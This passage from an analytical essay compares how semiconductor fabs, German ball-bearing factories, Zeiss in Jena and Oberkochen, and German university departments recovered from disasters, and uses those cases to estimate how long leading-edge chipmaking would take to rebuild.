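The worst of the three disasters was the earthquake of 11 March 2011, which stopped eight Renesas plants. Two weeks later, Renesas reported that seven were restarting and only Naka was still shut. According to Evertiq (2011), the company first hoped to resume part of Naka's production in July. Up to 2,500 people a day came to help, many of them from carmakers and toolmakers, so Renesas was able to restart both production lines in the first week of June, 12 weeks after the earthquake.

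Customers had to wait much longer for their chips. In May, Evertiq (2011) reported that Naka should return to its pre-earthquake rate of wafer starts by the end of July and begin shipping the finished chips at the end of August. Renesas first expected supply to return to normal by the end of October, then revised the date to the end of September, more than six months after the earthquake. Even then, some of the chips would come from its other plants and from outside foundries, which had begun to take over production in April.

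Toyota, which depended on these microcontrollers, took three months to return to its earlier output, according to a case study by Matsuo. Naka was only just restarting then, so Toyota presumably relied on stocks, substitutes and chips from elsewhere.

The fire of 19 March 2021 was much smaller. It started in a plating machine and burned about 5 per cent of the cleanroom, but it also damaged 23 machines, the water supply and the air conditioning, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Renesas semiconductor fab returns to 88 percent capacity after fire*. The damage stopped production in the whole building for four weeks. Production resumed on 17 April at just under 10 per cent of its former capacity, and Renesas aimed to restore all of it by the end of May (Renesas, 2021). The last replacement, a polishing machine, arrived only on 27 May, and the plant ended the month at 88 per cent (Renesas,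 2021). It fully recovered on 24 June, 97 days after the fire, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021).

If capacity rose steadily between those dates, the building lost about 53 days of output because of a fire in a twentieth of its cleanroom. Wafers have to pass through every kind of machine, so a fab that has lost all its machines of one kind can't finish any chips. Renesas waited ten weeks for its last replacement machine and needed four more weeks to bring it into use, which gives a rough idea of how quickly a fab can replace machines in ordinary times.

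The other earthquake struck on 13 February 2021, a month before the fire. Renesas stopped the plant to check for damage and was back at full capacity eight days later, according to Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation*.

### Fires at Wuxi and Nobeoka

On 4 September 2013, a fire stopped production at the memory maker SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China. The next day, the research firm TrendForce predicted that rebuilding the cleanroom would take at least half a year, based on fires at two Taiwanese chipmakers in the 1990s, according to Evertiq's *Fire accident in SK Hynix may lead to potential shortage* (2013). By late January 2014, the company expected production to be back to normal at the end of that month, according to *SK Hynix Q4 net profit hit by plant fire* (2014). That would be nearly five months after the fire, slightly sooner than TrendForce had predicted.

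Accounts differ on how quickly SK Hynix's Wuxi plant restarted after its fire. *China fire rattles world chip supply chain* (2013) reports partial production after three days. *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage* (Kuo, 2013) describes a month-long halt that cut the world's supply of DRAM by 10 per cent. They could both be right if the halt affected only the damaged part of the plant.

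After the fire at its Wuxi fab, SK Hynix immediately sent in hundreds of experts, who worked around the clock to decontaminate the cleanroom. The company replaced some of the burned machines with ones from another of its fabs, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SK Hynix's Wuxi fab to recover by mid January 2014*, and bought the rest new. Without a second fab, it would have had to wait for new machines to replace all the burned ones.

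The fire at Asahi Kasei Microdevices' plant in Nobeoka, Japan, did far more damage to the building. It started on 20 October 2020 and burned for three days, and part of the structure collapsed on the second day. According to Evertiq's *Clean-up started at fire damaged AKM's Nobeoka plant* (2021), the company did not plan to start clearing debris from the fifth floor until mid-April 2021, almost six months after the fire. SK Hynix had completed its whole recovery in less time.

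The 2020 fire at AKM injured no employees, according to Evertiq's *AKM is still puzzled by the fire from 2020*, so the company still had the people who knew how to make its audio chips. But it lacked a safe building. Renesas lent it some production capacity, according to Evertiq's *Renesas steps up and lends capacity to AKM after the fire*, but makers of audio recording equipment still had trouble getting chips.

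Some owners decide that a damaged fab isn't worth repairing. Within weeks of the 2011 earthquake, the American chipmaker Freescale announced that it would not reopen its fab in Sendai, which it had already planned to close at the end of the year. Repair times therefore come only from plants that their owners had good reason to repair, whereas after a worldwide loss of chips, owners would have reason to repair almost any plant.

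### Taiwan's earthquakes

Taiwan's fabs have been through several strong earthquakes, and most fabs were running normally again within days or weeks. After the September 1999 earthquake, which killed more than 2,000 people, the fabs in Hsinchu lost power for several days and had to replace many broken quartz parts. Most were close to normal output within a few weeks. After an earthquake near Tainan in February 2016, TSMC at first expected more than 95 per cent of its machines there to be working within two or three days, but it later found more damage than it had thought and warned of late deliveries.

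The two most recent cases involve leading-edge fabs with EUV machines. On 3 April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake since 1999. TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its machines working again within ten hours and had largely recovered by the end of the third day. None of its EUV machines were damaged. The company lost about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million), largely because it had to scrap partly processed wafers. An earthquake near Tainan in January 2025 was weaker but closer to some of TSMC's most advanced fabs, and it cost the company about NT$5.3 billion.

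TSMC had strengthened its buildings and anchored its machines after earlier earthquakes, and toolmakers keep service engineers in Taiwan. These recoveries show that a well-prepared fab can survive strong shaking. But TSMC never had to replace an EUV machine, so they provide little evidence of how long a fab would take to recover from losing one.

| Plant | Main damage | First restart | Full output | Outside help |
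|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu fabs, 1999 | Power cuts, broken quartz parts | Days | A few weeks | Emergency power, toolmakers |
| Naka, 2011 | Both production lines | 12 weeks | 4½ months for wafers started, 6½ for chips supplied (planned) | Up to 2,500 people a day, other plants, foundries |
| Sendai, 2011 | Earthquake damage | Never | Never | – |
| Wuxi, 2013 | Burned machines, dirty cleanroom | 3 days for part of the plant | Almost 5 months | Machines from another of the company's fabs |
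| Nobeoka, 2020 | Building partly collapsed | – | Not begun after 6 months | Capacity at Renesas |
| Naka, February 2021 | Slight | Within days | 8 days | – |
| Naka, March 2021 | 23 machines, 5% of the cleanroom | 4 weeks | 14 weeks | New machines, production elsewhere |
| TSMC, 2024 | Scrapped wafers, no EUV damage | Hours | About 3 days | – |

The condition of the building seems to have affected recovery time most. Where the building stayed sound, repairs took between a few days and about five months, much less than the roughly two years companies usually need to build and start a new fab. At Nobeoka the building failed, and work could not begin for six months.

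### German ball bearings

Germany's ball-bearing industry suffered a much larger loss of plant during the Second World War, but most of its workers were still available. About half of the country's ball bearings came from factories around one town, Schweinfurt. Output there fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level after heavy bombing in August 1943, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which examined the industry's records after the war. Production had returned to its pre-raid level by the autumn of 1944, despite further raids.

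The government had given one official unlimited priority for labour and materials, and he moved much of the work to other sites. The machine tools were much less damaged than the buildings around them, so workers could dig them out and use them elsewhere. Arms makers drew on stocks and redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing. The survey found no evidence that the shortage measurably affected essential war production.

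Anyone rebuilding chipmaking could copy some of this. Designing AI chips for surviving 7-nanometre fabs would be a similar substitution, and a government could appoint somebody with the same powers. But German industry's one-year recovery depended on machines, such as lathes, that can often survive a collapsing roof. An EUV machine almost certainly could not, because its mirrors have to be accurate to a fraction of a nanometre.

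### Zeiss loses its leaders and its machines

In 1945 Zeiss, based in Jena, was one of the world's leading makers of microscopes and other precision optics. Johannes Bähr's *Die Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung und die Stiftungsbetriebe im 'Dritten Reich'* (2014) gives a figure of 4,147 forced labourers at Zeiss in October 1944, or 29 per cent of all employees, which implies a total workforce of about 14,300.

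American troops held Jena from April to June 1945, before the Soviet army took over the region. According to *The Company's History of ZEISS* (Mühlfriedel and Hellmuth, 1996), the Americans took patents, design documents and some special equipment. They also moved 77 senior Zeiss employees west, according to Zeiss' *Geschichte der Standorte*. An old Zeiss brochure gives 126 men, but that figure includes staff of Schott, the sister company that made the glass. Either way, the group was a tiny part of the workforce but included many of its leading scientists and managers.

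Soviet officials then dismantled most of what was left in Jena. The CIA's *Organization of Zeiss, Jena* (1953) estimates that 96 per cent of the equipment went to the Soviet Union. Scientists, engineers and skilled workers went too. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*, they were among more than 2,000 German specialists whom Soviet soldiers took from their homes with their families, mostly for four to eight years.

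So one group had leaders but almost no factory, and the other had lost its machines and many of its best people but still had thousands of experienced workers.

### How soon each side made good optics again

The western group founded a company in October 1946 and moved into an empty factory in Oberkochen. Its documents on the old microscopes were too incomplete for it to resume Jena's work, so its engineers had to recalculate the optics. They introduced a new standard microscope in 1950, according to Schramm's *Präzision als Leitbild?* (2005), though Zeiss says the first was delivered from Göttingen in 1949. The group therefore took four or five years after leaving Jena to make a successful new product.

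Zeiss had more to rebuild with than 77 people and an empty building. Since 1911 it had been the largest shareholder in Winkel, a Göttingen microscope maker whose factory was in western Germany. The Zeiss brochure describes such affiliates and the worldwide sales organisation as the most important property that remained. By 1961, over 1,600 scientists, designers and skilled workers from Jena had also crossed the border to rejoin the company.

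Jena restarted sooner. In April 1947 the Soviet administration ordered the works rebuilt, and that summer it returned some of the dismantled machines, though many were too badly damaged to use. By the end of August the section that made aerial cameras had 5,500 workers, nearly as many as during the war, according to the CIA's *Re-establishment of the Zeise Works* (1947). Jena was making optical instruments again by 1948. By 1953 the Zeiss plants in East Germany had more workers and higher output than the whole company had before the war.

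At first, though, Jena's managers chose to make mostly the standard instruments of 1939, because so many customers were waiting for them. In 1953 the CIA reported that the research staff were second- and third-rate and that the plant had produced nothing basically new since its reconstruction. Output per machine was also lower than before, because raw materials were poor and people worked less efficiently.

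CIA's *Research and Development at Carl Zeiss, Jena* (1953), a second intelligence report, is more favorable. It lists several new models, including an electron microscope developed with the Technical University in Dresden. It attributes the slow start to the dismantling, which had destroyed all of Jena's scientific data and drawings. Staff spent most of the years from 1946 to 1952 replacing them and designing new test equipment. Both reports rely on unnamed informants, and the longer one includes a warning that its information had not been evaluated.

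If the dates are right, Jena was producing again about four years before it had finished replacing its records. Skilled workers could evidently make a familiar instrument without a full set of drawings. A fab could not restart this way, because technicians cannot remember a thousand machine settings precisely enough. Jena spent years redrawing its designs, which is a good reason to keep copies of a fab's recipes in several places.

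Supply problems also slowed Jena's recovery. Its crystal laboratory needed large platinum crucibles, but its two former suppliers had stopped making them. The laboratory worked with a single faulty crucible until a replacement arrived in June 1952, about six years after the dismantling began. A rebuilt fab would depend on far more specialized items from outside suppliers.

### What the two Zeiss companies can show

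The western company did better in the long run, but that doesn't show that its 77 experts were worth more than Jena's factory, because the two companies differed in other ways. Jena had helped to set up the new company, and DPMA's *In cooperation with science* reports that the two cooperated closely until 1953. Oberkochen could also trade with Western companies, while Jena had to work within a planned economy and often received poor parts or none. Jena lost still more people in March 1953, when the government arrested several of its ablest staff.

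The timing also counts against blaming the losses of the 1940s. Jena showed its first laser in 1964, four years after the world's first. A year later it had a laser instrument for analysing materials, which sold well. Schramm finds that the decisive change came around 1970, when Jena began to imitate other companies' products instead of developing its own. That was more than twenty years after the dismantling, and many of the specialists had long since returned from the Soviet Union. In 1979 Jena judged its microscopes to be about seven years behind the competition. Yet its next range, in 1982, had a type of optics that Oberkochen did not introduce until 1986, and most observers think its conventional optics could still compete when East Germany collapsed.

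The Zeiss case therefore suggests that losing leading scientists did little to stop Jena from making its existing products, but probably delayed new ones by several years. Oberkochen, where the western experts settled, now makes the mirrors for EUV machines. Jena's experience is fairly good news for a rebuilder, who would mainly want to make the chips of 2026 again. But a new line on new machines always has some new problems, and solving them is more like research than repeating an old product.

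### Dismissed scientists and bombed universities

In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) separately measured how losing people and losing buildings affected the output of science departments in Germany and Austria. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities. Some departments lost more than half their scientists, while others lost none. Allied bombs also destroyed university buildings unevenly during the war.

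Normally a good department attracts both good scientists and new laboratories, so nobody can tell which of them improves its research. But the dismissals and the bombs had nothing to do with whether a department's research was about to get better or worse. Departments that lost little therefore show roughly what would have happened to the others without the losses.

Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much departments normally differ. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced output by 0.05, a quarter as much. If the effects grow in proportion, losing half its scientists would lower an average department's output by one standard deviation, putting it below about 84 per cent of departments, while losing half its buildings would put it below about 60 per cent.

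Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less in 1980, almost 50 years after the first dismissals. Losing star scientists did by far the most harm, because stars attract other successful scientists. Departments that lost them recruited weaker people for decades.

That explanation makes the result less alarming for chipmaking. A good young physicist who avoided a weakened department could go to a stronger one, so other departments gained some of what it lost. If the whole world had lost its chip engineers, newcomers would have no better place to go, and a rebuilding project with unlimited money would attract excellent people. Many of the dismissed scientists also continued their careers abroad. The study therefore measures the losses of particular departments, not how long the world would take to recover the knowledge of people who had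 died.

The study's estimate for buildings probably understates the effect of losing a fab. Mathematicians need very little equipment, and university chemists in the 1940s could work in borrowed rooms with fairly ordinary apparatus. Process engineers without a fab can study records and run simulations, but they can't make a chip. The study also measures new research, while people rebuilding chipmaking would first need to repeat something that already worked.

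### What carries over to leading-edge chips

All the repaired fabs relied on companies that the disaster had not touched. After the 2021 fire, Renesas's Naka fab needed only a few machines and still waited ten weeks for the last one. A typical new fab needs about 2,000 machines, so building ten at once would require about 20,000. The ten sites would also compete for helpers. Renesas had 2,500 a day, and it would be hard to find that many for every site, especially if many of the people with the right experience had worked in the lost fabs.

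Most of the machines in those fabs also survived, and their settings still worked. Engineers only had to fit a few new machines into an otherwise unchanged process, so they had few possible causes to check when wafers failed, as in Intel's copied fabs. Repairs of three to five months are therefore consistent with an estimate of about two years to restart a whole process on new equipment.

The products were simpler too, except in TSMC's case. The repairs at Naka and Wuxi required no EUV machines, and the instruments made at Jena in 1948 used designs its workers had known for a decade.

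The fabs and the ball-bearing factories show that replacing a plant takes months, or about a year, if experienced staff can buy, borrow or dig out the machines they need. They can't show whether people matter more than plants, because nearly all the people survived. Fogbank comes closer to testing that, because both the plant and most of the experienced staff were gone. Building the new plant took longer than relearning the process. Of these cases, only Waldinger's study clearly finds that people matter more, and Zeiss supports that finding for new products but not for old ones.

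Losing the machines and losing the engineers would probably delay leading-edge chipmaking by similar amounts. ASML would need a little over three years to replace every EUV machine if it survived and kept to its expansion plans. If most of the engineers died instead, the work might take newcomers the five to six years that Rapidus has planned. Experienced people might need only two, so the loss could add three to four years. If both were lost, the delays would partly overlap, because newcomers could train while ASML built the machines.
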